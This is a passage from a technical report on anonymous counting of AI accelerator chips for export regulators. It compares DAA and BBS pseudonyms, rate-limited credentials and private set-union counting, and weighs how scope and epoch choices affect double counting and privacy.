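Bender, Dagdelen and colleagues (2012) analysed this function in *Domain-Specific Pseudonymous Signatures for the German Identity Card* and extended it so that the card can also sign messages under its pseudonym. They call a provider's scope a *domain*. Each domain has a certified group element *R*, and a card with the secret *x₁* computes its pseudonym from *R^x₁*. This is the same calculation as *N = B^f*, except that the base comes from an authority instead of a hash.

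To sign, the card must prove that the authority issued its secret. The authority gives each card a pair of numbers (*x₁*, *x₂*) for which *x₁ + z·x₂* always comes to the same total, where *z* is the authority's own secret. The card proves in zero knowledge that it holds such a pair and that its pseudonym contains *x₁*. The card doesn't have to handle a separate signature, but anyone who extracts the pairs from two cards can work out *z* and make up new valid pairs. For example, in the toy group, where exponents repeat every 11 steps, let *z* be 4 and the total be 5. One card could hold (3, 6) and another (7, 5), because 3 + 4·6 and 7 + 4·5 are both 27, which leaves 5 when divided by 11. Solving 3 + 6*z* = 7 + 5*z* gives *z* = 4, which is enough to make up new pairs such as (1, 1).

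Bender and colleagues rely on the card's hardware to keep the pairs secret. Bringer, Chabanne and Patey (2013), in *Collusion-Resistant Domain-Specific Pseudonymous Signatures*, call this a strong assumption and propose a scheme that doesn't need it. The assumption is too strong for counting chips, because an operator that broke open two of its accelerators could generate as many fictitious chips as it liked. Under DAA, the same operator would obtain two secrets and could imitate only two chips.

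### The BBS draft

Kalos and Bernstein's document is a working draft of the Internet Research Task Force, a research body for internet protocols. It builds on BBS (Boneh-Boyen-Shacham) signatures, which let an issuer sign a list of messages. The holder can later reveal some of them and prove in zero knowledge that it has a valid signature on the whole list. For example, a chip could reveal its model and hide everything else. Two BBS proofs made from the same signature don't match, so the draft adds a pseudonym for verifiers that need to link them.

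The chip and the issuer both contribute to the secret behind the pseudonym. In the simplest case, and in the notation used above for DAA, enrolment runs as follows:

1. The chip picks a random number *p* and a random mask *s*. It sends *C = Q^s · J^p*, where *Q* and *J* are public group elements, and proves that it formed *C* correctly. The mask hides *p*.
2. The issuer checks the proof and only then picks its own random number *q*.
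3. The issuer computes *C · J^q*, which equals *Q^s · J^(p+q)*. It has now added *q* to a number it can't see.
4. The issuer signs the result, together with any other messages, and returns the signature and *q*.
5. The chip computes its secret *f = p + q* and checks the signature.

The order matters because the chip commits to *p* before it receives *q*, so it can't control the sum. The issuer can't control it either, because it never learns *p*. Kalos and Bernstein want the issuer's number to stop anyone from reusing a stolen secret or commitment.

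The number the issuer adds also prevents an operator from hiding chips. An operator under a cap would want two chips to share a secret, because they would then show the same pseudonym and count as one. Suppose the operator arranges for two chips to pick *p* = 8 in the toy group. If the issuer adds 6 for the first chip and 10 for the second, the sums are 14 and 18, which reduce to 3 and 7 modulo 11, so the chips have different secrets.

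To compute a pseudonym, the chip hashes the scope string, which the draft calls a context identifier, in two ways. One hash gives the base *B* and the other gives a number *h*. The secret may be a list of numbers *f₀, f₁, f₂* and so on, in which case the issuer adds *q* to the last of them. The pseudonym is

*N = B^(f₀ + f₁·h + f₂·h² + …)*.

With a single secret number, the formula is *N = B^f*. A longer list of secret numbers is meant to preserve some unlinkability even if a quantum computer can one day solve discrete logarithms.

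The chip then produces a single proof that it has a valid BBS signature, that the hidden secret is among the signed messages, and that the pseudonym contains this same secret. The verifier needs only the issuer's public key and the scope string to check the proof.

A list of secrets could allow a Sybil attack if a dishonest holder could pretend that its list was shorter than it is. Suppose the list is 3 and 4, the base is 4 and *h* = 6. The exponent is 3 + 4·6 = 27, which reduces to 5, so the pseudonym is 4^5, or 12. If the holder could pretend that its list contained only the last number, it would also get the pseudonym 4^4, or 3, and one credential would count as two chips. The draft therefore makes the holder declare the length of its list at enrolment. The issuer signs that length as part of the credential, and the verifier checks that the pseudonym uses that many numbers.

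Kalos and Bernstein state this rule for an honest issuer. It stops one credential from yielding several pseudonyms in a scope, but it doesn't limit how many credentials a chip receives. By default, a new credential comes with a new *q* and therefore a new pseudonym, so a chip that enrolled again on Wednesday after a repair would be counted twice that week. The draft lets an issuer reuse the old *q* for a holder that wants to keep its identity, and a counting scheme would have to require this. The issuer would need to store *q* for every chip, which doesn't harm privacy because *q* doesn't reveal *f* without *p*. A dishonest issuer can still inflate the count by issuing unlimited new credentials, as under DAA.

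The draft is also unfinished. Version 03 has only placeholders for its security discussion and its proof of lasting unlinkability, and according to an editor's note, a further feature may change how holders make proofs and how verifiers check them. If a chipmaker built this version into its chips, later verifiers could reject their proofs.

### What two verifiers learn by pooling their records

Suppose that "Regulator A, week 1" gives the base 4, as before, and "Regulator B, week 1" gives the base 13. The chips with secrets 3 and 7 show regulator A the pseudonyms 18 and 8, and regulator B the pseudonyms 12 and 9. When the regulators compare their lists, they see four different numbers. The chip behind 18 could be the one behind 12 or the one behind 9. In a group of realistic size, the regulators can't tell from the numbers which pairing is right, for the same reason that nobody can match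 a chip's pseudonyms from two different weeks.

Bender and colleagues test this property against a stronger attacker than two regulators with shared files. Their definition gives the attacker every pseudonym, labelled by domain, and hides only which of them come from the same card. The attacker may also take over some cards and read their secrets. Bender and colleagues show that the German card's basic protocol protects the remaining cards under the decisional Diffie-Hellman assumption. However, Kluczniak (2016) questions the definitions used in this field in *Domain-Specific Pseudonymous Signatures Revisited*.

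If both regulators use the same string, the protection disappears because each chip shows them the same pseudonym. They can then merge their records line by line, including the site, the time and anything else either stored. Smyth, Ryan and Chen (2008), in *Direct Anonymous Attestation (DAA)*, call this cross-verifier linkability.

Pseudonyms alone don't prevent two regulators from recognising the same chip. Kalos and Bernstein assume that neither the revealed messages nor the network connection identifies the holder, but a data centre can easily violate that assumption. If a single accelerator in the fleet runs an unusual firmware build and reports the exact version, both regulators will recognise it whatever its pseudonyms are. A chip reveals less if it proves only that its firmware is on the approved list.

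### When the issuer colludes with a verifier

The issuer knows which chip it enrols, so a verifier that could match its records with the issuer's would learn each chip's identity. In 2007 cryptographers described two ways to do this with DAA.

One is the shared-basename flaw described in the last section. Smyth and colleagues give the example of an online service that registers its users and later checks their signatures, naturally using the same name for both. In the toy group, a chipmaker whose name gives the base 4 would record 18 next to the first chip's built-in key at enrolment, then see 18 again in the weekly count.

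After the repair, the same name gives different bases at enrolment and at signing. If the bases are 4 and 13, the chipmaker sees 18 at enrolment and 12 at signing. Two verifiers that share a string still get the same base, so the repair does not protect against them. The BBS draft avoids the enrolment problem because the chip sends the issuer a masked commitment instead of a pseudonym.

The other flaw can be exploited even when all the basenames differ. *On a Possible Privacy Flaw in Direct Anonymous Attestation (DAA)* (Leung, Chen and Mitchell, 2007) examines this attack, which Rudolph discovered. A DAA issuer has a long-term key, with which it certifies the shorter-term keys it uses to sign credentials. A dishonest issuer can create a separate shorter-term key for every chip and record which chip received which key. The verifier has to know which of these keys to use when it checks a signature,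 so it can report the key to the issuer, who looks up the chip.

Leung and colleagues consider the attack impractical on a large scale. An issuer that wanted to track 100,000 devices would need 100,000 public keys, and any honest verifier that kept a log would notice. If the signature didn't indicate its key, a colluding verifier might have to try all 100,000. Tracking one device or a handful is much easier, because the issuer needs only one additional key for each, and few people would find that odd.

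They propose that an independent authority certify the shorter-term keys too, or that an auditor publish how many credentials each key has signed. If the key that signed a device's credential had also signed 1,000 others, the published count would show that the device's credential was hidden among them.

An operator of AI chips can do part of this checking itself. The owner of one laptop can't tell whether other laptops have credentials under the same key, but an operator with 6,000 accelerators can compare all of them. If they share one key, the issuer has not marked any of them individually. It may still have marked the fleet as a whole, and the operator would need help from an auditor or other operators to find out.

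### Secrets made on the chip and secrets put there

Everything so far assumes that only the chip knows *f*. A manufacturer could instead generate *f* in the factory, write it into the chip and keep a copy. Scopes are public, so the manufacturer could compute *B^f* for every chip and every scope. With the toy secrets 3 and 7 in its files, it would know that regulator A's 18 and regulator B's 12 both come from the first chip. If each calculation took one millisecond, for example, it could compute a week's pseudonyms for 100,000 chips in 100 seconds. It could do the same for any past week whose records it obtained.

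Non-frameability would fail too, because a manufacturer that is also the issuer could sign itself a credential for a copy of an honest chip's secret and produce valid answers that match that chip's pseudonym.

Others can sometimes work out a secret even if the chip computes it itself. A TPM derives *f* from an internal seed, the issuer's long-term key and a counter, and Smyth and colleagues note that the seed dates from manufacture. A manufacturer that kept the seed could repeat the calculation, because the issuer's key is public and the counter has few likely values. A predictable random number generator would create the same weakness in the BBS draft, where the issuer already knows *q* and would need only to guess *p*.

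The signing scheme for the German card requires injection, because only the authority knows *z* and can create valid pairs. The authority therefore knows every card's secret. Kutyłowski, Hanzlik and Kluczniak (2018), in *Towards Practical Security of Pseudonymous Signature on the BSI eIDAS Token*, redesigned the scheme so that the issuer no longer knows the private keys and can't impersonate the card's owner. In their version, several authorities must agree before anyone can reveal who is behind a pseudonym.

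A manufacturer might defend injection as a way to guarantee that no two chips have the same secret, but the BBS draft achieves this with the issuer's *q*, which reveals nothing about the sum. Injection also lets the manufacturer trace smuggled chips, but a register of serial numbers would do the same with one less step.

An operator can't inspect a chip to find out whether the manufacturer kept a copy of the chip's secret, *f*. It can protect itself by having its own server add a random share to *f* before enrolment, as in the revised TPM design. The manufacturer would then know at most part of the sum, and the issuer's signature would still fix the whole sum.

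### Who chooses the scope?

An operator that chose its own scope strings could present one chip under many of them, so the verifier has to fix the string. But a verifier that can choose any string could abuse that freedom by agreeing with another verifier on a common string, or by using another verifier's string without asking. If regulator B requests an answer under "Regulator A, week 1", the first chip computes 18, which is its pseudonym in regulator A's records. If B also requests an answer under its own string in the same session, it learns that 18 and 12, its own pseudonym for the chip, are the same chip. B can then look up that chip in any copy of A's records that it obtains.

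Smyth and colleagues propose that the operator's server check each request. The server would make the verifier prove its identity, confirm that the basename fits that verifier and the purpose of the request, and refuse blacklisted basenames. The German card does some of this itself. In *Privacy Aware Authentication*, Kutyłowski describes how the terminal signs a challenge and shows a chain of certificates that establishes its rights. Because the pseudonym depends on a key in the provider's certificate, a provider can't simply enter a competitor's name.

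In the German approach, the authority that hands out the domain keys can convert pseudonyms from one domain to another if it creates both domains' elements as known powers of the same number. A regulator that chose its own bases could do the same. If the authority instead signs the scope string, and the chip hashes that string to get the base, the authority can control who may request pseudonyms without being able to convert them between domains.

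AI chips could apply the same principle through a public list of permitted scopes. Each entry would contain a string, the public key of the verifier allowed to use it, and its start and expiry dates. The chip would hold the list publisher's public key and compute pseudonyms only for strings with a valid entry. The chip would also have to hash the string, which the 2004 DAA scheme leaves to the server, because a chip given only the base could not check that it came from a permitted string.

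A check on the operator's server would often be enough to protect the operator's own privacy, since the operator has every reason to refuse improper requests. A check inside the chip helps when somebody else controls the server, such as a cloud customer, an inspector or an intruder. The public list would also require any two verifiers sharing a string to do so openly, so an operator could see in advance who could link what, and for how long.

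A drawback of such a list is that its publisher becomes a gatekeeper. The publisher could sign an entry for a favoured verifier without publishing it. To guard against this, chips could accept only entries with two signatures, for example one from the exporting state and one from the operator's own state. Smyth and colleagues thought a worldwide body for basenames undesirable and probably uneconomic, but they were considering online services of every kind, whereas probably only dozens of bodies at most would be entitled to count AI chips.

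### Between 6,000 and 12,000

Separate scopes make counts hard to combine. Suppose regulators A and B each count 6,000 chips at one operator. The operator has 12,000 chips if the two fleets don't overlap, but only 6,000 if the same chips answered both regulators. The total is the sum of the two counts minus the overlap, which the regulators can't see when their scopes are separate. If ten verifiers each counted 6,000 chips, the total could be anywhere from 6,000 to 60,000.

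An operator could exploit the verifiers' inability to tell whether they counted the same chips. If two exporting states had each licensed it to hold 6,000 chips, it could sell half of the 12,000 and show the remaining half to both states. Each state would get a correct count and be satisfied. Under a cap of 8,000, an operator with 11,000 chips could claim that most of them had been counted twice, and an honest operator with 7,000 could not prove that the same claim was true of its own chips.

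The details that chips reveal can narrow the range. Suppose A counts 4,000 chips of an older model and 2,000 of a newer one, while B counts 2,000 of the older and 4,000 of the newer. There must be at least 4,000 of each model, so the total is between 8,000 and 12,000. But each detail that narrows the range also makes individual chips easier to recognise.

### Four ways to find the overlap

Regulators A and B can't calculate the overlap from their records alone, because a chip's pseudonym in A's records has no recognisable relation to its pseudonym in B's. The chips must also supply either a value that is the same for both regulators or the secret itself. The four remedies differ in who can see this extra information.

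| Remedy | What it reveals | Whom it requires the operator or regulators to trust |
|---|---|---|
| One shared scope | Which of A's and B's records belong to the same chip, for that epoch | Both regulators, not to misuse the links; no additional party |
| A blind converter | Which records match within one batch | The converter, to process only approved batches |
| Private set-union counting | The size of the overlap | Each regulator, to submit its true list and not compare lists privately |
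| One monitor with the secrets | To the monitor, every chip's pseudonym in every scope | The monitor, for as long as the credentials last |

**A shared scope** is the simplest method. Along with its ordinary answer, each chip sends a second pseudonym under a string such as "Joint count, 2027" and a proof that both pseudonyms contain the same secret. The regulators compare the joint pseudonyms, and every match is a chip that both of them counted. The result is exact if both regulators accept credentials from the same issuer. A chip that enrolled with two DAA issuers has a different secret for each, so its pseudonyms would differ even in a shared scope. But every match also links one of A's records to one of B's.

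The chips could instead take part in a separate joint session, revealing only their joint pseudonyms. Nobody could then connect these with A's or B's ordinary records, unless the network connection identified the chips. But an operator under a cap could cheat by leaving chips out of the joint session. If it has 10,000 chips, of which 2,000 answered both regulators, it can leave out 2,000 and report 8,000. That total is consistent with the earlier counts, so the regulators can't object. For the joint count to be reliable, the chips have to send their joint pseudonyms with their ordinary answers, and someone has to disguise the pseudonyms to keep them private.

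*Group Signatures with Selective Linkability* (Garms and Lehmann, 2019) describes signatures that don't match until a separate party, the converter, processes them. A verifier submits a batch of signatures, and the converter transforms them so that those from the same signer show the same value. It does this obliviously, meaning it can't see whose data it is handling or which entries match. Links from different batches can't be joined.

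Suppose two chips have joint values of 4 and 2, hidden by encryption. The converter raises every value in a batch to the same random power, modulo 23, without decrypting it. If the power is 4, the regulators eventually see 3 every time the first chip appears and 16 every time the second does. If the power is 10 in the next batch, they see 6 and 12 instead. To find the overlap, A and B would submit all 12,000 answers as one batch and count the different values that came back.

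The regulators would still want to know that the values came from genuine chips. Fraser, Garms and Lehmann (2021), in *Selectively Linkable Group Signatures*, observe that the first scheme converts only pseudonyms, not full signatures. It suits cases where the party receiving the results also collected the original signatures. A treaty body that saw only the results would have to trust that they came from genuine chips. The 2021 scheme aims to address this by keeping signatures verifiable after conversion. In either scheme, the operator has to trust the converter not to side with a regulator, because it could then link any batches the regulator chose.

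**Private set-union counting** gives several parties the number of different items on their combined lists without showing anyone the lists. Fenske and co-authors published a protocol for it in 2017. A basic version for two regulators uses the same trick of raising values to secret powers. Suppose that A has the joint pseudonyms 4 and 2, B has 2 and 13, A's secret power is 2 and B's is 3:

1. A raises its values to its power, which gives 16 and 4, shuffles them and sends them to B.
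2. B raises these to its own power, which gives 2 and 18, and returns them in a new order.
3. B raises its own values to its power, which gives 8 and 12, and sends them to A in random order.
4. A raises these to its power, which gives 18 and 6, and looks for values on both lists.

One value, 18, appears twice, so one chip answered both regulators and there are three chips in total. A can't tell which of its own records produced the match, because B shuffled the list. If the real lists had 6,000 entries each and 5,000 matched, the total would be 7,000 chips.

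This version protects the regulators' lists from each other. It protects the operator less, because both regulators hold readable joint pseudonyms and could skip the protocol and compare them directly. The chips could prevent that by encrypting the joint pseudonym under a key shared by several independent parties. Those parties would do the shuffling and raising to powers, and none of them could link anything alone. A regulator that submits a list of one chip would still learn whether that chip is also on the other list, so the protocol needs a minimum list size or random noise in the result. A regulator could also add invented values, since nobody can check a signature on a disguised value.

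The BBS draft's solution is **disclosure to one monitor**. Kalos and Bernstein imagine a company that uses a different pseudonym with each vendor when it buys hazardous chemicals, so that the vendors can't work out its formulas or fix prices. The vendors report every sale, with the pseudonym and scope, to a public-safety monitor. The company gives the monitor its secret, which lets the monitor recognise all of the company's purchases.

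For chips, the regulators would send the monitor their 12,000 pseudonyms, and the operator would disclose its chips' secrets. The monitor would compute each secret's pseudonym in both scopes. If 7,000 secrets produced all 12,000 pseudonyms, the operator would have 7,000 chips. The operator could not lower the count by withholding secrets, because some pseudonyms would then match no disclosed secret. The monitor would not necessarily be able to sign in a chip's name, because the draft keeps the pseudonym secret separate from any other secret that ties the credential to its holder, and the monitor receives only the pseudonym secret.

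However, the monitor gains the same power to track chips as a manufacturer that injected the secrets. It can compute every chip's pseudonym in any scope, including future scopes, until the chips enrol again with new secrets. Chips would also need a command that exports the secret, encrypted for the monitor, and an attacker would try to misuse that command.

Two allied export regulators that already exchange records would lose little by choosing a shared scope once a year. Rival states are unlikely to agree on a monitor or on a converter run by either side. The union count with encrypted values and a divided key suits them best, because each side can hold one part of the key. Of the four options, it also requires the most work from the chip, which has to encrypt an additional value and prove that it did so correctly.

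## How long should a pseudonym last?

Giving each verifier its own scope keeps verifiers from matching their records with one another, but how much a single verifier can collect over the years depends on the epoch. If the scope string is "Regulator A, week 49 of 2026", each chip counts once between 30 November and 6 December. On 7 December the string changes to week 50, and every chip appears under a new value that the regulator can't match with the old one.

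How often the regulator counts is a separate choice. It could count every week under a scope that lasts a quarter. The weekly totals would still be correct, but the regulator would see the same pseudonyms for 13 weeks and could tell which chips had appeared or disappeared between counts.

The string has to specify the period exactly. Week 49 of 2026 starts on Monday 30 November in the international numbering, but on Sunday 29 November in a common American one. If two of the regulator's offices used different numberings, a chip could respond to one office under week 48 and the other under week 49 on that Sunday, and be counted twice. Writing the start and end times into the string avoids this.

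### A fixed number of answers per period

A count needs only one answer per chip per epoch. But a regulator might also want, for example, seven firmware reports a week from each chip, without being able to link them or the chip being able to send an eighth. Camenisch, Hohenberger and colleagues solved this problem in *How to Win the Clone Wars* (2006) for uses such as road sensors in cars and shared licences for online games. Their scheme lets a user authenticate anonymously up to *n* times per period.

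The user enrols once and receives a "dispenser" of tokens, which refills every period without further contact with the issuer. It contains the user's secret key, another secret number *s*, and the issuer's signature on both, which the issuer makes without seeing either. To use token number *i* in period *t*, the user sends three things:

1. A serial number *g^(1/(s+x))*, where *g* is a public group element and *x* encodes *t* and *i*.
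2. A tag *E = K·M^R*. Here *K* is the user's public key, *M* is a mask that the user computes from *s*, *t* and *i*, and *R* is a random number from the verifier.
3. A zero-knowledge proof that both values are correct, that the issuer signed the secrets, and that *i* lies between 0 and *n* − 1.

The proof hides *i*, but a dispenser has only *n* serial numbers per period, so a user who tries to authenticate *n* + 1 times has to repeat one. The verifier notices the repeat and can then identify the user. In the toy group, suppose the user's public key *K* is 18, the mask *M* is 2, and the verifier's random numbers are 2 and 3. The tags are 18·2², which leaves 3, and 18·2³, which leaves 6. Dividing 6 by 3 gives *M* = 2. Dividing 3 by 2² then gives *K* = 18, because 18·4 = 72 leaves 3. With only one tag, the verifier could not separate *K* from *M*.

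An earlier scheme by Damgård, Dupont and Pedersen allowed only one answer per period. A user who answered twice had to reuse the random number in a proof, which reveals the secret as in the Schnorr example. Each answer took 57 + 68*k* exponentiations, or 1,417 at *k* = 20, where a cheat succeeds with probability 1 in 2^*k*. The scheme by Camenisch and colleagues took 13 for one answer per period and 35 for the general case.

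Revealing the key is a harsher penalty than necessary for a census. An accelerator that restarted after answering and then answered again would accidentally reveal its identity. An extension to the 2006 scheme allows for such glitches by tolerating up to *m* repeats in a longer interval, such as a year. Those repeats can be linked to each other, but the user's key is revealed only if there are more than *m*. A DAA pseudonym is enough for a simple count, since the regulator can discard the duplicate.

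The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets technical standards for the internet, recently worked on a simpler design for websites that want to limit visits from people who hide their network address. Yun, Wood and Faz-Hernandez (2026), in *Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials Cryptography*, compute a tag from the client's secret *f*, a counter *i* and a base *B*, which is the hash of a public context string:

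*T = B^(1/(f+i))*.

The client proves that *i* is below the limit without revealing *i*. In the toy group, with *f* = 3, a base of 4 and a limit of two, the tags are 4^(1/3) and 4^(1/4). Since 3·4 = 12 leaves 1 when divided by 11, 1/3 is 4 and 1/4 is 3 in the exponent, so the tags are 4^4 = 3 and 4^3 = 18. A third answer has to reuse one of these tags, and the server rejects it because it has already seen that tag. The repeated tag links two answers but does not identify the client.

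A higher limit makes the count less exact. If a regulator allowed seven answers per chip and received 7,000 different tags, the tags could have come from anywhere between 1,000 and 7,000 chips. An exact count requires a limit of one, which turns the tag into an ordinary pseudonym.

A companion draft, *Privacy Pass Issuance Protocol for Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials* (Yun, Wood and Faz-Hernandez, 2026), suggests tying the credential to the current time window, so that it expires when the window ends. With weekly windows, 100,000 chips would need 100,000 new credentials every week. Putting the week in the context string used to produce the tag would instead let each chip keep the same credential from week to week.

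The design also requires the issuer and the verifier to be the same organisation, because checking an answer takes the issuer's private key. An outside auditor could not recheck the count without that key, and anyone who held it could create fictitious chips. The IETF working group abandoned the design on 22 July 2026 because it had not found an attractive version that would stay unlinkable against quantum computers, according to the companion draft's history page (Faz Hernandez, Yun and Wood, 2026). A machine that could solve discrete logarithms could recover a secret from stored tags and link them years later. DAA pseudonyms have the same weakness, which matters to a state that expects its fleet records to stay sensitive for decades.

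### Two systems that put the limit in the basename

Catarineu, Claßen and colleagues (2018), in *Preventing Attacks on Anonymous Data Collection*, used DAA for a system that collects data from a few million users, including search queries that improve the Cliqz search engine. They wanted to stop a single user from flooding the collector with false data. Each message carries a signature under a basename with three parts:

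⟨type of message, ⌊time/*K*⌋, *i*⟩, with 0 ≤ *i* < *N*.

The middle part is the number of the current period, which lasts *K* units of time, and *i* is a counter. The collector drops any message with a pseudonym it has already seen, so a user can send up to *N* unlinkable messages of one type per period. For a map that accepts one location every five minutes, *K* is five minutes and *N* is 1. Several limits can apply at once if the user signs the message once for each limit. For search queries, the limits were five a day in total and one a day for the same query.

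Unlike the IETF design, this system shows the counter openly. Two different pseudonyms under the same basename must then come from different users, and a high counter value could reveal a user who sends a lot. The software picks counter values in random order to hide this. A regulator of AI chips could use an open counter by reserving the value 0 for the census and letting chips use 1 to 7 for firmware reports. The regulator would get an exact count from the census and would be unable to link the firmware reports.

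The measured computing times were short. Signing took 5 milliseconds in a browser and 0.4 in native code, and joining took 20 milliseconds in a browser. The collector needed 6.8 milliseconds to verify a message, so one processor core could check 100,000 answers in about 11 minutes. Sending messages through the anonymising network Tor added more delay, with 95% arriving within 3.25 seconds, compared with 0.23 seconds without Tor.

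The issuer changed its keys every three days, after which each user had a new secret and new pseudonyms. Catarineu and colleagues warn that if the key changed mid-survey, one person could answer twice without the collector noticing. If chip keys changed as often, a quarterly census could count the same chip about 30 times, so a scope has to end before the credentials expire. The system relied on software keys instead of a security chip, and Catarineu and colleagues do not claim that it stops someone who registers many identities.

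*TrollThrottle* (Esiyok, Hanzlik and colleagues, 2020) applied the same idea to propaganda in online comment sections. Its basename consists of the day and a sequence number from 1 to the daily limit. All participating websites share the basenames and a public ledger, so the limit applies to a person's total comments across them.

Credentials in TrollThrottle last a week. The issuer then publishes a new key and updates the credentials of everyone it still accepts, without contacting them. Anyone it leaves out loses access. Users' secrets and their pseudonyms under a given basename stay the same, so the new key doesn't let anyone answer a survey twice. A chipmaker could renew credentials this way during a long census.

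Esiyok and colleagues simulated the busiest recent day on Reddit, with 4.9 million comments. Checking the signatures took three processor cores and cost $3.60, and the ledger grew to about 10.6 gigabytes. Signing took 58 milliseconds on average on the user's device, and verification took 21. They also found that the 2006 token scheme verifies faster but produces signatures at least twice as large, a drawback when a ledger has to store them.

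The limit makes cheating more expensive but not impossible. Esiyok and colleagues estimate that bots on the scale seen in the 2016 US election would have needed 24,178 stolen identities, costing about $634,500 in total. An issuer that colludes with the company checking identities can also create users at will, just as a dishonest chip issuer can invent chips.

### Five thousand chips, ten thousand pseudonyms

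Changing the scope every week makes double counting possible. Suppose an operator has a licence for 10,000 chips and has secretly sold half of them. On Sunday 6 December, the last day of week 49, the remaining 5,000 chips answer for site A. On Monday, the same chips answer for site B under week 50. The regulator now has two valid reports containing a total of 10,000 different pseudonyms, and if it adds them up, the fleet looks complete.

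The operator may not even have to move the chips. An attestation doesn't show where a chip is, so a server at site B could forward the regulator's requests to site A.

In general, *k* chips can produce *e·k* pseudonyms over *e* epochs. Reports from different epochs therefore prove only that the operator has at least as many chips as the largest number of pseudonyms seen in any one epoch, here 5,000. The 2006 token scheme has a similar weakness, because a user can make the permitted *m* repeats at the end of one interval and another *m* at the start of the next. Camenisch and colleagues added a version that applies the limit to any run of *W* consecutive periods.

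For chips, part of the solution is to use the same scope for all sites. If the scope string includes the regulator and the week but not the site, a chip has the same pseudonym wherever it answers that week, and the regulator can merge the lists and remove duplicates. The scope should also be the same for all operators, or two companies could lend each other chips for the count. Sharing a scope reduces privacy, because if a chip answers at site A on Tuesday and at site B on Friday, the regulator learns that it moved, or at least that the operator reported it in two places. If each chip answers only once a week, an honest operator reveals no moves.

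The sites also need a common census window inside one epoch, because a shared scope does not help if they report in different weeks. The window could run from Tuesday to Thursday, for example, to avoid the epoch boundaries, where clocks may disagree. With a shared scope and a common window, 5,000 chips can produce only 5,000 pseudonyms. This combination gives up the least privacy because the regulator never has to link one epoch to another.

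One chip can sign for several sites within a minute, so even a short window doesn't prevent double counting unless the sites share a scope. If they do, the window can last for most of the week without letting any chip count twice.

Sometimes sites can't report in the same week, perhaps because inspectors have to visit each one. In that case, each chip can add a second pseudonym under a scope that covers both weeks, as in a joint count by two regulators. Suppose the string "Regulator A, weeks 1 and 2" gives the base 6 in the toy group:

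| Chip | Week 1 only | Week 2 only | Weeks 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First chip | 18 | 16 | 9 |
| Second chip | 8 | 4 | 3 |

The regulator sees 9 and 3 in both weeks, so it counts two chips instead of four. It also learns that the chip with pseudonym 18 in week 1 has pseudonym 16 in week 2. If it used such a scope at every boundary, it could link each week to the next, and the weekly pseudonyms would give no protection.

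If the regulator used an overlapping scope once a year, that scope would link only two weeks. Sending the overlapping pseudonym in a separate message, as in a separate joint session, would also keep the regulator from chaining the links together.

### Who keeps the calendar?

The chip doesn't need a clock for the count, because the regulator knows the date and can reject an answer with the wrong scope string, as the collector does in Catarineu and colleagues' system. The regulator's nonce also prevents an operator from preparing answers early. For example, an operator that plans to sell its chips on Saturday can't have them sign next week's answers on Friday.

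The operator's privacy is harder to protect. Camenisch and colleagues require everyone to use the same name for a given time period, and never to reuse that name for another period. Verifiers have a reason to enforce the first rule, because a user with two names for one period could get extra tokens. Users need both rules, because a verifier could recognise a user by giving them a slightly different name for the period, and could link answers from different periods by reusing a name. A regulator of chips could link answers this way by sending the string for week 49 again in March, which would make every chip repeat its December pseudonym.

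The operator's server can refuse such requests, unless somebody else controls the server. A chip without a clock can protect itself by storing the number of the latest epoch for which it has answered each regulator and refusing requests for earlier epochs. A chip that was off from June to November would still accept a request for a week in September, but its answer would reveal nothing, because the chip gave no other answers in September to match it with.

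Because the chip has this memory, anyone who got it to answer for a week in 2099 would make it refuse every genuine request until then. The chip should therefore accept only strings signed by a calendar authority, which would sign each one when its epoch began. The publisher of the list of permitted scopes could act as this authority.

Damgård and his co-authors made the name of each period unique, without storing old names, by having every user contribute some randomness to it. Operators could similarly each add a random number to the regulator's string before the census. They would then all have to use the same combined string, because an operator with its own string could lend chips to the others without being noticed.

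### Chips that miss the count

A chip that is switched off throughout the census is not counted. Suppose 20 of an operator's 1,000 chips are under repair at any given time. A one-hour census would count 980 chips, while a week-long census would also count those that came back during the week. The regulator would still have to allow for repairs that last longer than the census.

An operator that had sold 20 chips could hide the loss within that allowance. Weekly pseudonyms would not reveal the sale, because the count would be 980 every week whether the same 20 chips were missing or different chips were under repair each time. Under a quarterly scope, an honest operator would show 1,000 different pseudonyms over the 13 weeks once every chip had answered at least once, while the dishonest one would show 980. To keep the weekly answers unlinkable, each chip could send its quarterly pseudonym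 only once, in a separate message.

Replacing a chip causes the opposite error. If a chip answers on Monday and fails on Tuesday, and its replacement answers on Thursday, the regulator counts two chips where there is one. TrollThrottle deals with a similar problem when a user forgets a password. The old credential expires at the end of the epoch, and the new one starts working in the next epoch. The same rule for chips would prevent double counting, but a replacement could go uncounted for up to a week under a weekly scope or three months under a quarterly one.

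Under a permanent scope, somebody has to remove the pseudonyms of dead chips from the list. If an operator replaced 50 of its 1,000 chips every year and nobody removed the old pseudonyms, the list would contain 1,200 pseudonyms after four years.

### What a short epoch hides from the regulator

Weekly totals do not show turnover. If 300 chips leave a fleet of 1,000 and 300 others arrive, the total stays the same whether the operator upgraded its hardware or smuggled 300 chips out and bought replacements. Weekly pseudonyms also don't let the regulator confirm that a chip has been retired. If an operator says it scrapped 100 chips in May, the regulator can't check whether those chips answered again in June.

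Changing pseudonyms also makes a missing chip's history harder to recover. If customs officers find a smuggled accelerator, a permanent pseudonym would let them look up when it last answered and for which site. With weekly scopes, they could have the chip compute its pseudonym for each past week and search the old lists. In the toy group, the first chip's pseudonym is 18 in week 1 and 16 in week 2. If 18 is on the first week's list but 16 is not on the second's, the chip stopped answering between the two counts.

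This works only if the chip accepts old scopes, but the chip is meant to reject them by storing its latest epoch. An exception could require signatures from both the regulator and an independent court. Investigators could then reconstruct one chip's history, but the regulator could not reconstruct the whole fleet's on its own.

For an export licence with weekly checks, the best compromise seems to be a weekly scope shared by all sites, plus a separate quarterly pseudonym. If chips answer only once a week, a daily scope would add six boundaries every week without giving the operator any more protection. A permanent scope makes sense only if the regulator is entitled to a register anyway.

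The following table assumes a fleet of 1,000 chips that answer at least once in every epoch, under one scope for all sites.

| Scope | Different pseudonyms in a year | What the regulator can link | Main weakness of the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily | 365,000 | Answers from the same day | It misses every chip that is off that day, and sites that report on different days can show the same chips |
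| Weekly | About 52,000 | Answers and moves within a week | It does not show whether the same chips are missing every week |
| Quarterly | 4,000 | Answers, moves and absences over about 13 weeks | A replacement chip counts twice or waits up to three months |
| Permanent | 1,000, plus replacements | Every answer for as long as the chip keeps its secret | The total includes retired chips until somebody removes them |

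## How much can a verifier learn about a chip over time?

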